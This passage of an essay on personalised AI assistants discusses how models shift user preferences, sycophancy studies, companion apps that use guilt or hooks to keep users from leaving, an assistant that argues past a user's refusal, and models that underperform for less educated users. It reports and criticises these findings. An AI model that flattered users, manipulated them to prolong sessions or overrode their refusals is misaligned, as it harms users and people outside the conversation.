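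| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Coaching, if it leaves preferences unchanged | May rule out almost every action |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step at a time | Coaching | Misses delayed harm and allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires a contested choice, and can still change the user |
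| ParetoUD | Every version of the user that could arise | May be no help at all | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues place ordinary preference training closest to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Flattery, or anything else in the reply that wins raters over, can therefore count in its favour. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants to eat better. Her assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. She ends up content with her diet, though at the start she would have been horrified to know this would happen.

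Using initial preferences would protect Alice, but it can fail other people. Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, so a therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In another case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

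The natural shifts and constrained objectives both require knowing how the user would have developed without the system, which nobody can observe. The constrained objective also treats good and bad influence alike, so it would forbid coaching that gave the student a love of chemistry as well as answers that destroyed that love.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is meant to allow only influence that no version of the user could object to. It permits a policy only if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant. It then rejects any permitted policy if another permitted policy is better for one version and no worse for the rest.

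Suppose an evening without the assistant is worth 5 points to the student's initial self and 6 to the later self, who would copy from a friend. Compared with that evening, coaching is 1 point better for the initial self and 5 points worse for the later self. A finished answer is 1 point worse for the initial self and 3 points better for the later self. The initial self would then accept the assistant only if it coached at least as often as it gave answers, and the later self only if it gave at least five answers for every three coaching sessions. No mixture satisfies both, so the assistant must do nothing.

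If an evening alone were worth nothing to either self, ParetoUD would permit both always coaching and always answering, without favouring either. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction, since inaction always passes its test. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative but are cautiously optimistic about assistants, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory of changing selves.

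### Can we add up the scores of different selves?

The total of 40 for finished answers is valid only if a point means the same to both versions of the student. The later self may use higher numbers, and nobody can be both selves at once to compare the scales. If each of the later self's points is worth less than about 0.72 of one of the initial self's, coaching scores higher even by real-time reward, because 4 + (36 × 0.72) is just under coaching's 30.

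The problem resembles that of combining the preferences of different people, a comparison the philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he argues that someone facing a choice that will change their values should use a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. He came to this view after long deliberation over whether to adopt a child, when his current values might have favoured staying childless and his values as a parent might have favoured adopting.

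The result can depend on how much weight each version of the student gets. Suppose both versions judge all five sessions. The initial self scores coaching at 30 and answers at 20, while the later self scores coaching at 5 and answers at 45. Coaching has the higher weighted score only if the initial self gets more than 80% of the weight.

The student's later self also exists only if the assistant supplies the first answer. If that self's approval counts as a reason to create it, an assistant could justify almost any influence by changing the user into someone who approves of it. A person who decides to adopt a child at least chooses to become someone with different values, whereas the student only asked for help with a problem.

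The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences transformative. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, explains that these give people knowledge they couldn't have gained otherwise and change their core preferences. Someone deciding whether to have one can't know beforehand how much they will value the result. According to *Who are you?*, Paul concludes that people cannot make these choices both rationally and authentically.

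Copying a homework answer is not transformative in this sense, and a student can probably imagine caring less about chemistry. A long relationship with an AI companion might come closer. The more an assistant could change someone, the less we can infer from their initial agreement about whether they would want the result.

### How much do preferences about AI change?

People's stated preferences for AI behaviour can be quite stable. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of good AI behaviour from two years earlier, in 2023, and 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. The only theme that became significantly more common was personalised guidance, which 49.8% of participants wanted, up from 42.2%.

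This result is weaker evidence of stability than it first appears. Almost half of the participants (46.8%) edited their descriptions, by 121 characters on average. Kirk and colleagues call these edits small, but they had asked for only two to five sentences. People may also tend to agree with their own words when they see them again. Someone can keep a general wish, such as for honest and useful answers, while greatly changing how they use an assistant. For example, the student could still endorse the October request while clicking thumbs-up on finished answers every night.

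Experiments that randomly assign people to different systems provide better evidence of induced change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and tried to build a relationship.

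In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, but faster with relationship-seeking AI. Participants who used these versions also had a stronger wish for future AI companionship at the end of the month, by 5.8 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

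This pattern is more worrying than the one in the student example, where the later self at least enjoys the finished answers more. In the trial, 23.0% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that relationship-seeking AI produced one more such case for every 23 people than relationship-avoiding AI did. They describe this pattern as a sign that dependency may be forming, which is not a clinical diagnosis. Much of the growth in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

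An assistant can also change how people see their friends and family. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. In the longest, which lasted three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People generally preferred to seek advice from those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group.

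The sycophantic group also rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they did not spend less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that they had come to judge these interactions against the chatbot. People in the neutral group rated feeling understood by those around them 0.56 points higher than feeling understood by the AI, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points.

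These effects are small, and the change in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, with little sign of further growth. The change didn't depend on personalisation, since the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. A provider that followed this choice would please most users at the time, but might make their conversations with friends less satisfying.

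Both trials can show that a system changed people on average, but not which individuals would have changed anyway. A provider would need to know this before discounting a particular user's wishes.

### Following current wishes

The simplest rule is to do what the user wants now. It leaves the decision with the person who has to live with the result, which avoids much of the charge of paternalism. It is the right rule when the student has learned something or changed degrees.

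Current models often fail to follow changes in a user's preferences. Li and colleagues generated six-month chat histories in which simulated users mention life events but don't state how their preferences have changed. For example, one user who enjoyed Socratic discussion wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive. All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered only 52.8% of questions correctly. Everyday performance may be better, because the researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong when they couldn't see the history.

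For two of the newest models, accuracy rose by 11 to 22 percentage points when one added sentence stated the change. A student who has changed degrees should therefore tell the assistant what follows from the change, for example that they now want full solutions. But if the student makes the request because of the assistant's own influence or a bad evening, following it gives the same result as real-time reward: the assistant keeps supplying answers, and the student keeps approving.

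### Keeping to earlier commitments

People sometimes want protection from their later wishes. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from the story of Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore anything he said while the Sirens sang. A user does something similar when she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food.

The student made a weaker commitment, because they asked for hints but did not ask the assistant to refuse if they changed their mind. An assistant should treat an earlier request as binding only if the user clearly wanted it to be, and even then the arrangement needs an end date and a way out. Otherwise, like initial reward, it holds people to preferences they have outgrown.

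An assistant can also give too much weight to its own idea of what the user wants. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes a hypothetical worker who keeps saying they are too tired to write a report. Earlier chats indicate that the job matters to the worker, so the assistant treats each refusal as a reason to find a better argument. Eventually the worker gives in, writes the report and trusts the assistant more. The example shows how an assistant can let a commitment the user never made override a plain refusal.

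### Asking again

Asking the user avoids some of this guesswork, and people seem to like being asked when there is real doubt. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) showed annotators 500 dialogues and asked which kind of reply they preferred.

| Kind of reply | Preference settled | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
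| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjusts to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Even when the dialogue showed that a preference had changed, most annotators wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer options before adjusting. But they were judging other people's conversations, and might have less patience with questions in their own.

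When a preference was uncertain, the eight models in the study picked a suitable reply from four options 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but wrote one only 36.9% of the time. They mostly acted on the old preference. When the researchers told them which kind of reply to write, they wrote it on 95% of turns, so it might help if a product decided whether to ask the user, as a separate step, before writing the reply.

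The answer to such a question is still only as reliable as the preferences behind it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have raised this problem about nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. But Pettigrew explains that if the nudge changed the person's values, they may approve only because of that change. Kanwal and Tran's proposed standard of reflective endorsement has the same weakness, since it judges the whole course of events by the person's final preferences. They therefore combine it with other limits, including some on manipulation.

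The timing of the question matters because the assistant can affect what the student wants from it. It has had little chance to do so before it gives its first finished answer, but by December the student's reply may partly reflect two months of easy answers. The student is also likely to reply differently when tired at midnight than on a free afternoon. The wording can push the student one way too, so the assistant should describe both options in equally favourable terms.

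### Discounting induced change

A more direct response is to consider how a preference came about as well as what it is for, and to give less weight to preferences that the system has caused. The philosophical case for this draws heavily on Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the fable to discuss adaptive preferences, which adjust to what is available without the person choosing the adjustment. A student who finds the hints hard and then decides that chemistry isn't worth understanding may have formed a preference in this way.

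An assistant can rarely tell what caused one person's preferences to change. A provider could randomly give some students coaching and others answers, then compare what the two groups come to want. This would show the average effect, but not whether a particular student had lost patience because of the assistant or a bad teacher.

It would also be wrong to discount every induced change in preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If good coaching leads a student to enjoy hard problems, that preference is induced too, and the assistant should not ignore it.

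When an assistant may have influenced a user's preference, checking that preference is safer than overruling it. For example, an assistant that has been giving a student answers for weeks could suggest a few sessions of coaching and then ask which the student prefers. A student who still wants answers after trying both has given better evidence of their preference than one who has only had answers, although the coaching will have had some influence too.

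### Tracking slow and fast preferences separately

People can want things at several levels at once. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. A student's wish to go to bed and wish to become a pharmacist can both be real preferences on the same night, so a single score for what the student wants loses information.

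Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, built a memory system that separates lasting preferences from temporary ones. It saves what users say they like as short notes and keeps two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each user. The vectors are combined to help decide which notes the model receives:

Effective vector = β_L × long-term vector + β_S × short-term vector

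The two β values set how much the long-term and short-term vectors count. The long-term vector carries over between sessions, while the short-term vector starts each session at zero and fades as the conversation continues. In tests with simulated users working on maths and coding tasks, the full system solved about as many problems as a strong alternative, with fewer timeouts and less user effort.

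This design helps with passing moods, because the effect of one tired evening on the short-term vector disappears. It helps less with induced change, because both vectors learn from the same signal, which the system estimates from words such as "thanks" or "redo" in the user's next message. If the student says thanks for finished answers every night for two months, the long-term vector will come to favour them too.

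A builder could guard against this by using different evidence for each record. Clicks and thanks would affect only the current session, while the student's longer-term goal would change only when the student said so. On a bad night in November, the assistant could give the finished answer, keep the October goal and ask about it at the weekend. If the student repeatedly ignored the question, the assistant should let the goal lapse, because asking for hints in October did not commit the student to wanting them all year.

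## Settling conflicts between the user's wishes and other goals

Even when an assistant knows what the student wants now, it may have reasons not to provide it. Suppose that the night before a graded chemistry worksheet is due, the student asks for full solutions to hand in, and the teacher grades on a curve. Writing the solutions would please the student and help the provider keep a paying customer, but it would teach the student little and could lower classmates' marks. The provider has to decide how much weight to give each consequence.

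### Goals that protect people and goals that serve the provider

Providers build two kinds of goals into conversational AI. Protective goals, such as accuracy, safety and fairness to people outside the conversation, are meant to benefit the user or other people. Commercial goals, such as engagement, subscriptions and advertising income, are meant to benefit the provider. Developers can add both kinds to the same training score, but the two do not equally justify overriding a user's wishes.

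The classmates have their own claim to fair marks. Accuracy is usually part of what the student asked for, since a wrong solution is no use. Protecting the student's learning is a weaker reason to refuse, because it is open to the objection of paternalism, but the student at least stands to gain from it. The provider's claim to the agreed price doesn't entitle it to shape the advice. If the student asks how to revise and the assistant recommends whichever method takes the most messages, the student gets worse advice and probably won't notice.

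When the user's wishes conflict with another goal, it helps to imagine the assistant telling the user its reason. A student who is told "Your class is graded on a curve, so I'll work through a similar problem" may dislike the reason but can dispute it. If the assistant kept a hint vague to prolong the chat, the trick would stop working as soon as it told the student why.

Providers need revenue because large models are expensive to run and many people use them free of charge. This need justifies charging, limiting free use and showing adverts that users can recognise as adverts. It may even justify giving free users a smaller and less accurate model, if they know about it. It does not justify distorting advice to earn more, because a provider can raise money in these other ways. For example, an advert for a revision guide beside the answer takes a little of the student's attention. But if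 the publisher's payment decides which guide the assistant recommends, the recommendation is no longer much use to the student.

A provider that keeps commercial goals out of its answers may lose users to a rival that doesn't. This strengthens the reply, but it is a better argument for rules that bind every provider than for letting each of them manipulate its users.

Commercial goals and goals that protect people can be hard to separate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, lists three aims: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate". A refusal on safety grounds may serve the third aim more than the second. A commercial goal can also protect people, as when a provider hoping to sell to schools makes its assistant better at teaching. A builder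 therefore has to look at how a goal affects a particular reply, whatever the goal is called.

### How agreement can harm someone else

A user's wish for agreement can conflict with the interests of people who aren't there to give their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in arguments between people. They first compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

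On general advice questions, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper's chart suggests that this means percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts. In the third test, they endorsed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Across all three tests, the paper reports that the models' rate was 49% above the human rate.

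The news site The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

These rates exclude replies that took no explicit position. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions produced a reply that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. The models were also fairly old. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in the study's preprint, which has the same title, that they ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

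Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect the people who read them. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in one of four disputes and read a single reply. One of these also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI system. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict, such as excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

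Afterwards, participants rated how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologising, improving the situation or changing something about themselves. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed their ratings, in points on a seven-point scale, compared with a version that disapproved of what they had done.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
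|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship with the other person. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

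Participants still preferred the sycophantic version. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed, and trust a source more when its verdict favours them. Many participants also seem not to have noticed the flattery, since they often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often, which gave readers less reason to doubt the verdict.

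Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label reduced the advice's effect on participants' judgement, although they trusted it less when they thought it came from an AI system. A provider therefore can't solve the problem by making its assistant sound less friendly or by reminding people that it is a machine.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. According to the preprint, the live chat's instructions told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic version may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other may have made them more willing, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Nobody had judged the conflicts that participants brought to the live chat, so some participants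 may also have been in the right. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

Naveed and Fain included an ordinary chatbot for comparison, which Cheng and colleagues did not, and found that people did not rate flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Part of the preference for flattery that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be a dislike of being condemned.

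### How agreeable the ordinary chatbot is

Hall and Hart (2026) published an experiment on chatbots in *Computers in Human Behavior*. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean-language account of the study, 438 people each chose a romantic or relationship problem that was bothering them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, and a popular model with its default settings.

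People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and depth of thought.

This fits Naveed and Fain's result, and it suggests that challenging users loses the provider some goodwill. However, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they made better decisions. As Lee points out, each person had one conversation about one kind of problem, and someone having a hard day may reasonably want comfort. Over several months, people might also come to trust a chatbot that challenges them.

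More recent figures for one assistant look better, though not for relationships. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of personal guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic used a classifier to check for willingness to push back, firmness under challenge, praise in proportion to merit, and frankness. This differs from counting endorsed actions, so the figures don't show how much models have improved since 2025.

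A lot may depend on such conversations. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, in which 44.1% had used it for mental health or psychological counselling. Of those, 17.8% said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, though the survey did not cover whether the advice was good.

If a provider keeps whichever version of its assistant more people return to, it will tend to keep the more agreeable one. Engagement then takes priority over the interests of a friend or partner who isn't in the conversation, even though no one decided that it should.

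### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A user's wishes sometimes plainly conflict with the provider's commercial goals, as when the user wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this moment in apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. In three sets of real conversations with chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the proportion exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. An app can therefore detect from a farewell that the user is about to leave.

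The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers then checked whether the reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or ignoring the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried adverts | Sold premium extras |
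|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. The three apps with adverts include both the most and the least manipulative of the five commercial apps, so advertising alone doesn't explain the differences.

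To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages. After the polite farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had "one more thing" to say, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. All five tactics kept people longer, including the most aggressive, in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm.

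Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In about three quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, often politely.

Such tactics may not even help fund the service. In a final experiment, they made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticise it to others. Needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. The tactics that gain extra minutes may therefore lose the company customers later, although the experiment measured intentions, not cancelled subscriptions.

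The audit doesn't prove that the companies designed these replies. Several of the apps let users create characters, so some of the clingy replies may come from how those users wrote the characters, or from a model playing a dramatic role. The source makes little difference to the user, and a company that knows about the pattern and leaves it in place is still responsible. The experiment also tested only a first meeting with a stranger, so its results don't show how someone would react to a companion they had known for a year.

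A longer goodbye does not amount to addiction either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, which found that people form bonds that matter to them, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A provider can still wrong users without making them addicted if it prolongs a conversation after they say goodbye, because they have made their wishes clear.

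If a student says goodnight and a study assistant offers to check tomorrow's problems, the offer may be helpful or may be a way to extend the session. The offer is easier to defend if the assistant says what it is offering, has a reason related to the student's work, and accepts the first "no".

### What OpenAI's rules say

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with some of these conflicts directly. In it, OpenAI says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". For its own products, such as ChatGPT, the company also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This roughly matches the distinction between protective and commercial goals. The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for judgement, though, since somebody has to decide whether the student's extra half hour was worthwhile.

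The Model Spec settles conflicts between instructions through a chain of command. Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level takes precedence. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. These rules cover areas such as catastrophic risk, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Below them are defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Users can shift the tone and style by the way they write, but they can change the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only through an explicit instruction.

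Avoiding sycophancy is one of the defaults. If the assistant applies the truthfulness rule as written, it will not falsely say "well done" to a student who sounds discouraged, because the student's mood is not an instruction. The student could still explicitly ask for only praise, and the assistant could then give it.

The rules give less protection to people outside the conversation who face only a small harm. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer helps and mentions that the industry is heavily regulated, while the rejected one begins with ethical questions. OpenAI explains that it would be judging morality on a very broad scale if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. That is a serious reason for restraint, particularly for a company with so many users, but such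 restraint leaves the classmates, and the friend who is owed an apology, largely dependent on the user's goodwill.

Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, and the models may not follow them. OpenAI says that it usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, and that training can accidentally teach habits that contradict it. The company has released test scenarios covering the rules. Outsiders would find it harder to check a promise about what OpenAI intends to optimise for, because a model trained to benefit users and one trained to retain them could give the same reply.

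### One request under four methods

To compare methods for settling conflicts, we can score three possible responses to the student's late-night request. The assistant could write the full solutions, work through a similar problem that isn't on the worksheet, or give only hints. We give each option an invented score out of ten for each goal.

| Option | Student's wish now | Learning | Fairness to classmates | Provider's revenue |
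|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solutions | 9 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Similar worked problem | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Hints only | 3 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

**A fixed order of priority** ranks the goals and uses a lower one only to break ties. If the user's instruction comes first, the student gets full solutions. If fairness comes first, the student gets hints, which score 9 on fairness against 8 for full solutions. A fixed order is predictable and hard to get around by arguing, but putting fairness first here gives up three points on the student's wish to gain one on fairness. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions by who gave them, rather than ranking goals. None of the hard rules that OpenAI describes covers homework, so a general-purpose assistant would probably write the solutions. In a tutoring application, the school's ban on complete solutions to graded work would outrank the student's request.

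**Weighted trade-offs** multiply each score by the importance of the goal and add up the results:

Total = 0.5 × wish + 0.3 × learning + 0.2 × fairness

With these weights, the similar problem scores highest at 6.4, ahead of hints at 5.7 and full solutions at 5.5. Under this method, a large gain for the student can outweigh a small loss of fairness, and the result is the compromise that many teachers would choose.

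But enough of one goal can then outweigh any other. Suppose the student pleads, and the system lowers its estimates of how much they want the similar problem and the hints to 3 and 1. Full solutions now win by 5.5 to 4.9, although the request is just as unfair to the classmates as before. The provider can also change the result without anyone noticing. If it gives revenue a fifth of the total weight and shrinks the other weights to make room, full solutions win by 6.4 to 6.1. Any revenue weight above about 15% is enough, and the student has no reason to suspect anything because they got what they asked for. OpenAI found with GPT-4o that adding a new reward can unintentionally weaken an old one.

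**Hard limits with free choice inside them** set a minimum for some goals and let the user choose among the replies that meet it. If any acceptable reply must score at least 5 for fairness, full solutions are ruled out and the student gets the similar problem, which is the most welcome of the remaining options. Neither pleading nor revenue can override the limit. Kirk and colleagues' three tiers have this structure. The limit is hard to place, because a difference as small as 4.9 versus 5.0 decides whether a reply is allowed. A limit that is too low protects no one, while one that is too high makes the assistant a nuisance to people whose requests harm nobody.

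**Selectable roles** leave more of the decision to the user. Anderson and colleagues propose three: a concierge, which does what the user asks, as today's assistants do by default; a collaborator, which thinks the problem through with the user; and a coach, which challenges the user when it matters. The chosen role would change how much weight the system gives to support, truthfulness and the user's independence.

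The methods give different results depending on whether the worksheet counts towards the student's mark. If it is only practice, all three options are equally fair to the classmates.

| Method | Graded worksheet | Ungraded practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, user's instruction first | Full solutions | Full solutions |
| Fixed order, fairness first, then the user's wish | Hints only | Full solutions |
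| Weighted trade-offs, without revenue | Similar worked problem | Full solutions |
| Hard limit on unfairness | Similar worked problem | Full solutions |
| Role: concierge | Full solutions | Full solutions |
| Role: collaborator | Student and assistant solve it together | Student and assistant solve it together |
| Role: coach | Hints only | Hints only |

Most of the methods protect the classmates to some extent, but when the work is ungraded, only the collaborator and the coach do much to help the student learn. That seems right, because learning is mainly the student's own concern, and choosing a role lets the student say how much it matters. Roles are a poor way to protect anyone else, since a student who wants to hand in the assistant's work will choose the concierge.

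The right role can also change during a conversation. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which a user mentioned distress or lost sleep while the assistant carried on as an enthusiastic collaborator. They note that current systems have few ways to change role deliberately. They suggest responding in steps, starting with a nudge, then a challenge, and recommending outside support only when the stakes are high.

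Some people think a provider can create such roles through instructions alone, without changing the model's training. Anderson and colleagues reply that training a model for quick approval will continue to undermine those instructions. Instructions did help in a study described by Lee, in which De la Rosa and Madisetti ran 1,280 simulated conversations where users expressed delusional beliefs to eight models. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user reduced affirming replies by 73.8%, and having the model also check its own answer brought the reduction to 77%. No real patients took part, and the study doesn't show whether real users would cancel their subscriptions when the chatbot disagrees with them. Instructions look worth trying first because they are cheap and easy to reverse, but a provider would need to check that they still work late in a long conversation.

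### Combining the methods

No single method handles the whole request well, but several can be combined. A fixed order suits the few rules that should never be overridden, such as those against helping with serious violence. Hard limits suit fairness to people outside the conversation, who can't bargain for themselves. Within those limits, the user can choose a role, and the system can use weights for the many small choices that remain, such as how long a hint should be. The provider should leave revenue out of the score for replies, but can pursue it through prices, usage limits and recognisable adverts.

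The assistant often won't know which case it is dealing with. A photograph of a worksheet may not show whether the work is graded, and treating every student as a cheat would insult the ones who are revising. The assistant can ask in one line. If the student lies, most of the responsibility moves to them, as it would if they had lied to a human tutor. The assistant should ask more questions, or help less, as the possible harm to others grows.

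The same reasoning applies to someone who describes a quarrel with a friend and asks for confirmation that they were right. The assistant needs to protect the absent friend more than a concierge would, but it doesn't need to lecture the user. It can sympathise with the hurt, say how the friend might see the matter, and decline to judge who was right from one person's account. Cheng and colleagues' tests of neutral replies suggest that the assistant has to mention the friend's side, because the user may otherwise take its silence as agreement.

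A developer can test for commercial influence by sending the assistant the same request from accounts that differ only in their value to the provider, such as one with a paid annual subscription and one whose free trial ends tomorrow. It may be fair to show the trial user a reminder about prices. If that user also gets more praise, vaguer hints or a longer goodbye, the provider's commercial interests are influencing the replies.

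## Checking that personalisation treats users fairly

Comparing accounts that differ in one respect can also show whether an assistant serves some users worse than others. This is separate from the fairness it owes to people outside the conversation, such as classmates. It covers three questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another:

- **Does everyone get equally good answers?** A student who writes in a dialect needs chemistry that is as accurate as anyone else's.
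- **Do minority preferences count in shared training?** If most users like finished answers, the shared model may stop giving hints to those who want them.
- **Who is harmed when the system pleases people?** Easy agreement may do little harm to most users but a great deal to someone in a crisis.

### When different treatment is fair

Personalisation treats people differently by design, so fairness can't require identical replies, and it sometimes requires different ones because the risks to users vary with age. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits for users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18. OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic role-play with them, and sets tighter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance.

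One test is to keep a person's needs the same and change only the group they seem to belong to. If the answer becomes less accurate, less complete or less frank, the treatment is unfair. If the person's needs also differ, the answer should change to meet them, but lose no more than necessary. For example, a chemistry student who says English is their second language may benefit from shorter sentences, but still needs all the chemistry.

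Personalisation also requires good enough evidence of what the user needs. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, mentions that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. A name is poor evidence of taste, though the recommendation would be reasonable if the user had said they liked Korean food.

### Unequal answers

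Some of the largest gaps were found in models that are now old. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers of English. On science questions, GPT-4's drop in accuracy for less educated users was not statistically significant.

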